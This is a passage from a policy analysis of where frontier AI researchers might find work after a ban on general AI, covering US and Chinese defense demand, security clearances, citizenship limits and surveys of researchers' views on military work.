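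The scheme has only seven part-time advisers, and conflict-of-interest rules bar them from any matter that affects their own finances. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, could not work on any AI program in his reserve role, though he had been very helpful on talent management. A researcher who had lost a laboratory job would have fewer conflicts, unless they still held the company's stock. In 2026 the Army shortened its process for commissioning skilled civilians by about a year. It could therefore enlarge the scheme quickly, but it would need to offer full-time work if it wanted researchers to build systems as well as give advice.

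### Chinese buyers

If China joined the ban, its laboratories would also have researchers to spare, and the PLA already buys AI from many suppliers that could employ them. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two of the contracts in their collection. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them had been founded after 2010. But the state-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging $747,340 compared with $170,048 for the private ones.

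Universities may offer the easiest route into this work. Fifty-five research institutions won at least two contracts, and most were civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua seven. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of military ties rates as low risk, won five. The contracts were for applied work with clear military uses, such as mapping software for unmanned vehicles. A professor whose work on general models became illegal could take on a project like this without changing employers.

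But the contracts are small. The average private contract is worth $170,048, which might pay a few engineers for a year. The notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than 3% of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025. McFaul and colleagues could see only public notices, so the total for all Chinese military AI is certainly higher, perhaps many times higher.

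There are also more suppliers than contracts. The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract, and each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so other losing bidders do not appear. The PLA published 1,249 AI-related notices from May to December 2024, compared with 1,039 in the same months of 2023. At that rate of growth, the existing bidders could probably meet most of the new demand without an influx of researchers from the frontier laboratories. Those researchers might improve the quality of the bids, though, and a university or a small company would have good reason to hire one or two of them for that.

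### Rival employers

If a ban leaves specialized AI legal, many civilian employers would still want the same people as defense programs. Someone who has trained networks on large data sets could work for a drug company or predict prices for a trading firm. Robotics companies need reinforcement learning, and almost any large company needs help running language models. Few of these jobs require a security clearance, so employers can often fill them in weeks.

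Under a ban, a government could strengthen the civilian side by spending on medical research some of the money that would otherwise draw idled researchers into weapons work. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, argued that American AI policy should favor uses such as disease detection and self-driving cars over national security, though he was criticizing a 2024 White House memorandum and did not consider a ban. The Pentagon's 2026 request suggests that Washington currently favors defense.

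Past moves show how well the civilian employers compete. Gehlhaus and colleagues found the following destinations for technical workers who left Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft or Netflix for another sector between 1998 and 2021:

| Destination | Share |
|---|---|
| Other software companies | 51.5% |
| Finance | 7.4% |
| Defense contractors | 1.7% |
| Manufacturing | 1.7% |
| Management consulting | 0.9% |
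| Department of Defense | 0.2% |
| Other industries | 36.8% |

Finance attracted about four times as many people as defense. Workers from the rest of the software industry moved to defense more often, with 6.6% of those who changed sector going to contractors or the Department of Defense. These shares already reflect who was eligible, who was willing and who got an offer. If 3,000 to 12,000 people were idled, the share for the six large companies implies that about 60 to 230 would enter defense, and the share for the wider software industry implies about 200 to 800.

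The real number could well be higher. Most of those workers chose when to leave and could find similar work elsewhere, which a strict ban would prevent for many frontier researchers. The data also end before the recent boom in defense startups. The study probably counts some defense startups as ordinary software companies, because it relies partly on a list of the 100 largest defense companies.

The layoffs that began in 2022 are a better test in one respect, because people did not choose to leave. About 701,000 technology employees lost their jobs between January 2022 and December 2025, according to a public tracker cited in Bai, Li and Ma's *Thy Bust, My Boom*. Many went into other industries. Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) reports that about half of the technology workers who changed jobs before mid-2022 left the industry, compared with more than 60% of those who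 changed jobs in mid-2023. Catacora's *Laid Off Tech Workers Flee To New Industries* (2023) reports a similar share from LinkedIn data.

Very few laid-off tech workers seem to have gone into defense. KVIA's *Where laid-off tech workers are going* ranks the 25 industries that took the largest shares of workers laid off in late 2022. Software publishers took 24.5%, universities and colleges 2.3%, commercial banks 1.6%, and warehouse clubs such as Costco 1.1%. No defense or aerospace industry is on the list, which includes industries that took as little as 0.6%. Some defense work may be counted in other categories, such as communications equipment, which includes satellites and took 1.5%. According to Revelio Labs, aerospace and defense did attract a larger share of technology workers than before the layoffs, but the largest gain, in education, was only a little over one percentage point.

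The technology layoffs are only a loose comparison for a ban. Only 22% of the people affected were software engineers, according to research that the consulting firm BCG cites, and AI researchers would have been a much smaller group. Junior workers were also more likely than senior ones to leave the industry. Companies usually try to keep their best researchers when they lay people off, but a ban would release them. Those researchers would probably get more offers than the average worker laid off in 2022, from both civilian and defense employers.

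Idled specialists may scatter among many small employers that could never have hired them before. Bai and colleagues found that after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, companies outside the technology sector grew their workforce by about 2.5% more in areas with mass technology layoffs than similar companies did elsewhere. Most of the clear growth was at companies with fewer than 50 employees, in industries that included retail and construction. Large companies as a group showed no statistically significant effect, and the researchers did not track defense separately.

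### What would run out first

Money would not be the first limit on hiring, because a United States government that badly wanted these specialists could pay for them. Employing 12,000 of them at $500,000 each would cost $6 billion a year, about 3% of the $203 billion that the Senate bill provides for military research, development and testing. Money could be short at the beginning, since managers of other programs would fight to keep their share and a new budget can take a year to pass.

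Defense programs would probably run out of suitable jobs before they ran out of idled researchers. Collaborative autonomy might offer 100 to 1,800 jobs, depending on Congress, and a company like Anduril might add a hundred or so a year. Cyber and intelligence agencies could add more, but they rarely publish their hiring plans. Unless those agencies are expanding very quickly, American defense programs could use hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand frontier researchers in the first year. By most of the estimates, a strict ban would idle more than that. Judging by public contracts, China also seems to have more suppliers than work.

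Weapons programs could be short of people with the right skills. Suppose Congress approved the full $53.6 billion for drones in the same year as a ban. The programs would need engineers who understand small chips, sensors and flight control, but most of the idled applicants would know about language models. The programs would have to retrain these applicants, which could take a year or more, or pay self-driving engineers enough to leave jobs that the ban had not affected.

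## Security clearances and citizenship

Defense programs could not employ every researcher they wanted. Much of their work involves classified information, which the US government shows only to people it has investigated and, with narrow exceptions, only to US citizens. Getting a clearance takes months, and many frontier AI researchers are not citizens.

### From job offer to clearance

An American language-model researcher who takes a job at a defense contractor after a ban cannot apply for a clearance herself. Her employer, which must hold its own clearance as a company, has to sponsor her for work that requires one. She then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. The government is replacing the form with a simpler questionnaire, but the change has barely begun. The *Trusted Workforce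 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, published by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, counts a little over 300 of the new forms for April to June 2026.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then investigates her. It makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Investigators check her records and may interview employers, neighbors, friends and family, according to a former CIA executive in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Officials called adjudicators read the file and decide whether she may see classified information.

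She may get interim access before that decision. DCSA completed about 91,200 interim determinations for contractors in fiscal year 2025. Federal agencies also use preliminary determinations, which let a new employee start work after a few quick checks, though not necessarily on anything secret. These take about 24 days for high-risk posts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reports that about 80% of the people being vetted can start work before the final decision. That figure is less encouraging for weapons or intelligence work, because it includes many jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half of the agencies supplied data.

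People with a Top Secret clearance still need separate approval for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which includes most intelligence from sensitive sources, and for special access programs, which include some weapons. The CIA and some other agencies also require a polygraph test. Contractors have complained for more than a year that the military's process for nominating their staff for SCI is inefficient, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where industry and government discuss security rules.

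ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports DCSA's latest average times for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

If the contractor started the researcher's case on 1 January, it would get an answer around 1 September on average. More than half of that time would pass after the investigators had finished. SCI approval or a polygraph could make the wait longer.

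It is hard to tell whether contractors are waiting longer than before. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave an average of 156 days for a Secret clearance in March, but that average left out the slowest tenth of cases, and the new average includes them. The Performance Accountability Council reports that, government-wide, the whole process for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, still above its target of 75.

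Clearance timeliness statistics from before fiscal year 2025, when the agencies began using a corrected method of calculation, are less reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, mostly because the earlier method was faulty.

Automation might shorten the wait further. In June 2026, DCSA claimed that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described software that makes very small decisions and passes the results to a human. Average waits are still measured in months, so the claim can apply only to parts of the process so far.

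### What 2,000 more applicants would do

American defense programs might be able to use about 2,000 frontier researchers in the first year of a strict ban. Even if all of them needed a Top Secret clearance, they would add very little to DCSA's work. In the year to March 2026, DCSA handled about 142,000 initial high-risk investigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's report for the previous quarter. Another 2,000 would be an increase of 1.4%, or about five days' work at the average rate. Some of those investigations may have been for posts that don't involve a clearance, but even if only half were for clearances, the increase would be 2.8%. If the ban idled 12,000 people, the top of the earlier range, and all of them applied, DCSA would have about a month's extra work.

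The agency's backlog already changes by much more than the number of extra applications a ban would bring. It fell from 291,200 cases in September 2024 to 222,700 in April 2025, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. By early 2026 it had fallen to about 101,000, then rose by 20,000 in a single quarter, ten times the extra applications from a ban. The Performance Accountability Council's supplement gives a much higher figure for that quarter, over 152,000, partly because of follow-up on alerts about people who already have clearances. Investigations still got faster on average while the backlog grew.

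DCSA's capacity would therefore not limit the whole flow, but queues could form at particular agencies, especially if most of the researchers wanted the same kind of cyber or intelligence work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A few hundred AI researchers would greatly lengthen a queue of that size, and polygraph examiners could be scarcer than investigators.

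The delay would still reduce the flow somewhat, because people can take other jobs while they wait. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting, but it gives no number. If one candidate in twenty left each month, which is a guess, a third would be gone after eight months. Researchers with savings from their stock could afford to wait, but they would also have the best offers from civilian companies.

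### Ways to start sooner

A contractor can hire the researcher immediately and give her unclassified work. Much of a specialized system can be developed without secret information. She could build a network that recognizes vehicles in commercial drone footage, and cleared colleagues could later adapt it with classified images. But she might never learn how well it performs on the classified images, so she couldn't fix its mistakes there. Cyber operations are harder to divide this way because the target and the method of entry are often secret.

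Uncleared people can also work for contractors whose main business is classified. These contractors need some cleared staff to deal with the customer, but others can write simulators, maintain clusters or test general-purpose software. If a frontier team were hired together, clearing two or three members might be enough at first, provided they could explain the military problem to the others without revealing secrets.

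Agencies can ask for faster treatment of important cases. DCSA's 2027 price list includes a "Priority" service for agencies outside the Pentagon. This would speed up the investigation, but it may do little to speed up the decision that follows, which now takes longer. People who already have a clearance can move much more quickly, and the Pentagon takes up to two days to accept an existing clearance when someone changes posts within it. Few frontier researchers are likely to have a clearance, though former government employees and some security staff might.

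A president can go further and grant access before an investigation is complete. In January 2025, Donald Trump did this for new officials, authorizing interim access to Top Secret and compartmented information for up to six months. A government that needed AI researchers as urgently could presumably do the same for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance routes do not adequately support bringing in outside AI experts quickly in a national security crisis. Agencies might have more time after a ban, though, since it would be negotiated over months and they could prepare.

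### Citizenship and export controls

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally restricts access to classified information to US citizens, so non-citizens are not eligible for a normal security clearance. This includes permanent residents (green card holders), even those who have lived in the country for decades. They can usually apply for citizenship after five years of permanent residence, but someone on a temporary visa may wait years for a green card first.

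The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which an agency can grant to a foreign national whose special expertise it needs for a specific project. The person can see information only up to the Secret level, and only if the United States could release it to their country of citizenship. A British or Canadian researcher might qualify, but a Chinese researcher almost certainly would not, because the United States does not share military secrets with China.

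Export controls can exclude foreign nationals from weapons work even when none of it is classified. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), showing a foreign person technical data about a weapon counts as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum count as US persons, so they can do such work without a license. Other foreign nationals need one, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for China. Separate rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses.

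| Researcher's status | Classified work | Unclassified work under ITAR | Other unclassified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes, with a clearance | Yes | Yes |
| Green-card holder | Rarely, up to Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Visa holder from a close ally | Rarely, up to Secret | Usually needs a license | Yes, if the visa allows the job |
| Visa holder from China | Practically never | Practically never | Legally possible |

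AI research often starts out general, and published research falls outside ITAR. A Chinese national at a university could therefore improve an object-recognition method that a contractor later uses in a missile. But once the contractor adapts the method to a particular missile's sensor, the code is likely to be export-controlled. A contractor with one shared code base may find it simpler to hire only US persons than to keep controlled work separate from the rest.

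Political pressure could further limit how many foreign researchers US government laboratories accept. In January 2026, senators warned in a letter that thousands of Chinese nationals who work at these laboratories or have access to them could compromise the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's large AI project, according to The Washington Times (2026). The letter confirms that the laboratories admit foreign researchers, but it also suggests that Congress might not accept many more from idled AI companies.

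### How many frontier researchers are foreign nationals

The most specific claim comes from *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consulting firm Gladstone AI (Harris and Harris, 2025): "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals". Harris and Harris support this by quoting an unnamed senior researcher at one leading laboratory, who put the foreign-born share of laboratory researchers at "well over 50%" and called the share of Chinese nationals "pretty high".

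This is thin evidence. Someone born abroad may have become a US citizen long ago, and "pretty high" could mean 15% or 40%. The researcher probably knows their own laboratory well but may not know the others. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* reports, citing TIME, that Gladstone AI released the study to the public in redacted form, so readers can't check whether the hidden passages contain better evidence. A large fraction could plausibly be Chinese nationals, but the published text does not establish it.

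The share of researchers who are non-citizens matters more for clearance eligibility than the share who are Chinese. Suppose that 55% to 65% of the researchers were born abroad, in line with "well over 50%", and that a quarter to a half of them have since become citizens. Both ranges are guesses. Out of 1,000 researchers, about 510 to 730 would then be citizens, and the other 270 to 490 could not get a normal clearance.

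If a ban idled 3,000 people, about 1,500 to 2,200 of them would be citizens, rising to about 6,100 to 8,700 if it idled 12,000. These figures are somewhat too high for the United States, because the earlier count includes staff in London and China. At the low end, there might be too few citizens to fill a couple of thousand defense jobs, especially since some would not want one. At the high end, the programs would fill their jobs before they ran out of citizens. The citizenship rule could therefore limit how many people move into defense programs after a mild ban, or one that leaves most staff in place, but probably not after a severe one.

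Not every citizen would get a clearance. Harris and Harris report that China's intelligence services pressure people abroad, including some US citizens of Chinese origin, through their relatives. An adjudicator who knows this may take longer over an applicant with parents in Shanghai, or turn them down. Harris and Harris want the government to make much more use of Limited Access Authorizations and to build a faster vetting process for AI researchers that also draws on public and commercial data. Their proposals are meant for a national project to build superintelligence, which a ban would forbid, but an agency could use the same process to staff a cyber program. Better vetting might admit more foreigners from allied countries while excluding more people with ties to China.

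### Where excluded researchers would go

Most non-citizens would probably look for civilian work in the United States first. Those on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another legal status or leave. A large company could hire a good researcher in that time, but after a strict ban thousands of people might be looking at once, and some would have to go abroad.

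Researchers excluded from American defense programs could then join those of their home countries. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of being a Communist. He left in 1955 for China, where he went on to lead the missile program. But China had hardly any rocket engineers when he arrived. It now has many AI researchers and, judging by its public contracts, no shortage of military AI suppliers, so one more specialist from California would make much less difference than Qian did.

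China does want such people. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) said the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to China. Whether returning researchers would work on weapons depends largely on whether China had joined the ban. If it had not, they could continue with general AI at a Chinese laboratory, which would seriously harm the ban but not directly help weapons programs. If it had joined, general-AI work would be illegal there too, and they would compete with idled Chinese colleagues for specialized jobs, some of them military.

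Returning researchers could bring useful knowledge as well as labor. Harris and Harris report that researchers at frontier laboratories think a single insight could make training a frontier model ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If China observed the ban, researchers there could not lawfully use such an insight to train a frontier model. Some methods would carry over to small specialized models, but nobody has shown that the gain would be nearly as large.

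China also vets people who handle state secrets. Its secrecy law divides them into three grades, requires a review before they start, and restricts foreign travel and later employment. Chinese officials would presumably be suspicious of a researcher who has just spent ten years in San Francisco, for the same reason that American officials are suspicious of an applicant with family in Shanghai. Such a researcher might start on the public contracts that universities win, since these may involve few secrets.

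Britain is less strict about citizenship than the United States but puts more weight on residence. Its Security Check, roughly comparable to an American Secret clearance, is not formally limited to British citizens, though some posts can be, and the intelligence agencies require citizenship. Departments usually expect about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to Top Secret material, but they have some discretion. A foreign researcher who had worked at Google DeepMind in London for six years might therefore be eligible for some British defense jobs, while a Briton returning from six years at a Californian laboratory could have trouble getting Developed Vetting.

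## How willing AI researchers are to do defense work

Some researchers who could get a security clearance would turn down defense work. The best evidence on how many comes from three surveys taken between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and before most of today's staff at frontier AI companies joined them.

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover whether AI researchers would do defense work. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed people who already work in national security, whose answers can't stand in for those of laboratory staff. The newer evidence is that employees of several AI companies have protested against military contracts since 2018, and a few have resigned.

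### Three surveys from 2019 to 2021

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. On military work, respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, or logistics algorithms for storing and transporting supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three uses. The questionnaire defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

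A CSET study by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, deals more directly with who would take a defense job. Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six American cities, asking whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38% of respondents were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

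The largest survey is RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, surveyed engineers at large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defense contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. It asked how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI, but someone may be comfortable with a weapon and still not want to build it.

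| Survey | Dates | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% |

With response rates this low, the results could be badly off if people's views affected whether they replied. RAND told recipients in its invitation that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was paying for the study, which may have put off some of the people who most dislike the Pentagon. Aiken and colleagues tested for this by removing references to defense from some of their invitations, and the response rate did not noticeably change. This is mildly reassuring, but they warn that the people who answered may still differ in attitude from those who didn't. Their sample size is also slightly uncertain, because a later CSET comparison gives 164 replies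 and a 1.4% response rate without explaining the difference.

None of the surveys reports separate results for frontier laboratories. Four-fifths of the respondents in the 2019 survey worked in universities, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. The surveys also provide almost no data on China. Zhang and colleagues had so few respondents who did research there that they excluded this group from their comparison of trust in the two countries' militaries.

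### How answers change with the use

People's answers depended heavily on what the AI would do.

| Use | Answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| The same, in collaboration with allies | 81% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers | 42% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
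| Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed to others working on it | Zhang and colleagues |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed to others working on it | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed to others working on them | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lethal force without human supervision | 71% uncomfortable | RAND |

The willingness figures come from an experiment in which Aiken and colleagues showed each person one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts, chosen at random, and asked how willing they would be to work on it if their company was considering a bid. Only 19 people read about headsets for American soldiers, so the 42% represents eight people. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The general pattern is more reliable, because average willingness was significantly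 higher for the two relief projects than for the two battlefield ones.

Even the battlefield projects were fairly mild. A headset can make a soldier more effective, but it does not choose targets. Fewer people might have volunteered to work on missile guidance.

In the RAND survey, nearly 90% of respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, which suggests that most engineers are not pacifists (Edwards 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). But at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. According to CSET's comparison, respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with a group of protective and non-battlefield uses, including intercepting unmanned weapons by force.

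The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes a large sum for defenses against drones, and a researcher who refuses to help drones find people might agree to work on those defenses. Slightly more than 40% of respondents in the CSET survey said a defensive application would make them more willing to take on Pentagon work.

Surveillance and cyber operations suit laboratory researchers better than weapons do, and surveillance drew much less opposition. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average answer in the 2019 survey was −0.3 for surveillance, −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons and 0.5 for logistics. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Aiken and colleagues asked about cyber operations. The CSET respondents rated the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, slightly unfavorably on average, but they mostly rated the Navy favorably.

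### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to develop software that finds and classifies objects in images, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and several employees resigned.

Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Most AI researchers seem to have approved. In the 2019 survey, 59% supported the withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

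Protests elsewhere were less successful. Some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft kept bidding and won it in October 2019. After the protest at Google led the company to leave Maven, the Pentagon found other people to do the work, and it has since given Palantir's Maven Smart System a long-term place in its budget.

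Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles in February 2025 and announced a contract for classified military work in April 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI use on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The others were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a BBC report.

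### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic is not among the eight, although it was working for the Pentagon before the dispute. It signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about Claude, Anthropic's general model, which the Pentagon wanted to use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says in a court filing that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

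| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins to use Claude under a usage policy written for government |
| September 2025 | The Pentagon insists on all lawful uses |
| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree or risk losing its contracts |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
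| 4 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| August | A federal judge in California strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The account of the February events comes from Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup*. According to the same article, Google and OpenAI employees accused the Pentagon of threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force Anthropic to supply its model.

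The two courts reached different results because the designations rest on different laws. The California judge found that the Pentagon violated Anthropic's free speech rights. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on a company's actions, not its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the model might refuse a task the military considered necessary.

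The dispute was still open in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposes a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

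The dispute is better evidence of how much military work AI companies will accept than of their refusal to do it. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, yet it was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for anything except two purposes. An Anthropic researcher who shares the company's position could work on cyber defense, logistics or foreign intelligence without contributing to either excluded purpose.

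The designation could still make such a move harder. It lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so a former Anthropic researcher might not be able to use the model they know best. Defense managers who see Anthropic's limits as a security risk might also hesitate to hire people who helped write them.

### How many signed and how many left

The dispute led to protests at other companies. More than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, Google's general model, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Employees of Google and OpenAI also published a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It had 957 signatures by 4 March, according to *"우리는 분열하지 않는다" 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026), though Fortune (2026)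 later put the number at nearly 900. Some employees of the two companies then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Those who signed the joint letter asked their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, but did not reject military work as such. A second letter, in April, went further. More than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and the signatories feared that the military could use Google's models for weapons or mass surveillance without employees finding out.

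OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of Anthropic's dispute. 김 reports that OpenAI added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance after critics objected that the military might use its models to spy on civilians. The protests may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI kept the contract. Google also signed a contract, which allows any lawful government purpose and says that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its models.

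Far fewer people resigned than signed the April letter. A Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October, and the BBC found others who had left or were about to. These three departures amount to about one for every 190 signatures. Even if ten times as many people left quietly, they would equal only about 5% of the number who signed.

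In the 2019 survey, by contrast, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google's contract doesn't commit it to building such weapons, and because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Still, it would be unwise to take the 31% as a forecast.

Resignation counts also miss the most common kind of refusal, in which people at a large company object to a military project and work on something else. Zhang and colleagues found that among respondents who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% of all respondents were opposed and about 55% would avoid the project.

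For predicting the effects of a ban, researchers' willingness to avoid defense jobs is a more useful measure than their willingness to resign in protest. An idled researcher who objects to weapons can simply not apply for defense jobs, without having to give up a salary.

Signatures are an imperfect measure of opinion too. By an early count, more than 90 of the 4,500 people then employed at OpenAI, about 2%, had signed the joint letter. Some who agreed with it may not have signed. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbids her to criticize Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google says it protects employees who raise concerns.

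Liguori's case also shows why objections do not always reduce the number of people American defense programs could hire for classified work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped work the day after Google announced its classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. But as an Italian living in London, she could not have got a normal American clearance anyway.

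### Whether a ban would change people's minds

Survey respondents had other good jobs, so they could turn down Pentagon work without losing much. Aiken and colleagues asked about a project that respondents could accept or decline without leaving their employer. After a strict ban, many researchers would have lost the work they liked best, and some who would have refused defense work in 2020 might accept it.

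The nearly 40% of CSET survey respondents who were neutral about Pentagon work are the most likely to be persuaded to do it. Respondents most often named interesting problems as a benefit of that work, followed by access to unique resources. A ban would leave fewer interesting problems in general AI, while a defense program could still offer unusual data and large computers. The most common objection, discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work, would remain.

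Doing defense work after a ban would also mean joining a company that makes little except weapons, which is a bigger step than helping with a military project at Google. Researchers who objected could still earn a living, since civilian companies would compete to hire them. Worse job options outside defense would probably make researchers more willing to do defense work, but perhaps not by much for those with the strongest objections.

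Researchers' willingness could also depend on how threatening foreign rivals seem. In the CSET survey, 40% of respondents who were already positive about Pentagon work said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who were negative. If China joined the ban and kept to it, some researchers might feel less need to help their own country's armed forces. If the ban collapsed or a war began, those already sympathetic to defense work would be the most likely to take it up.

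Frontier laboratories probably also employ more people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI than the companies in the surveys did. Biddle describes a wave of researchers who have quit because they fear that AI might turn against humanity. Kirsch said he left because he thought Google's governance was inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely. Nobody seems to have measured whether these two concerns usually go together, but if they do, frontier staff would refuse defense work more often than the surveys suggest.

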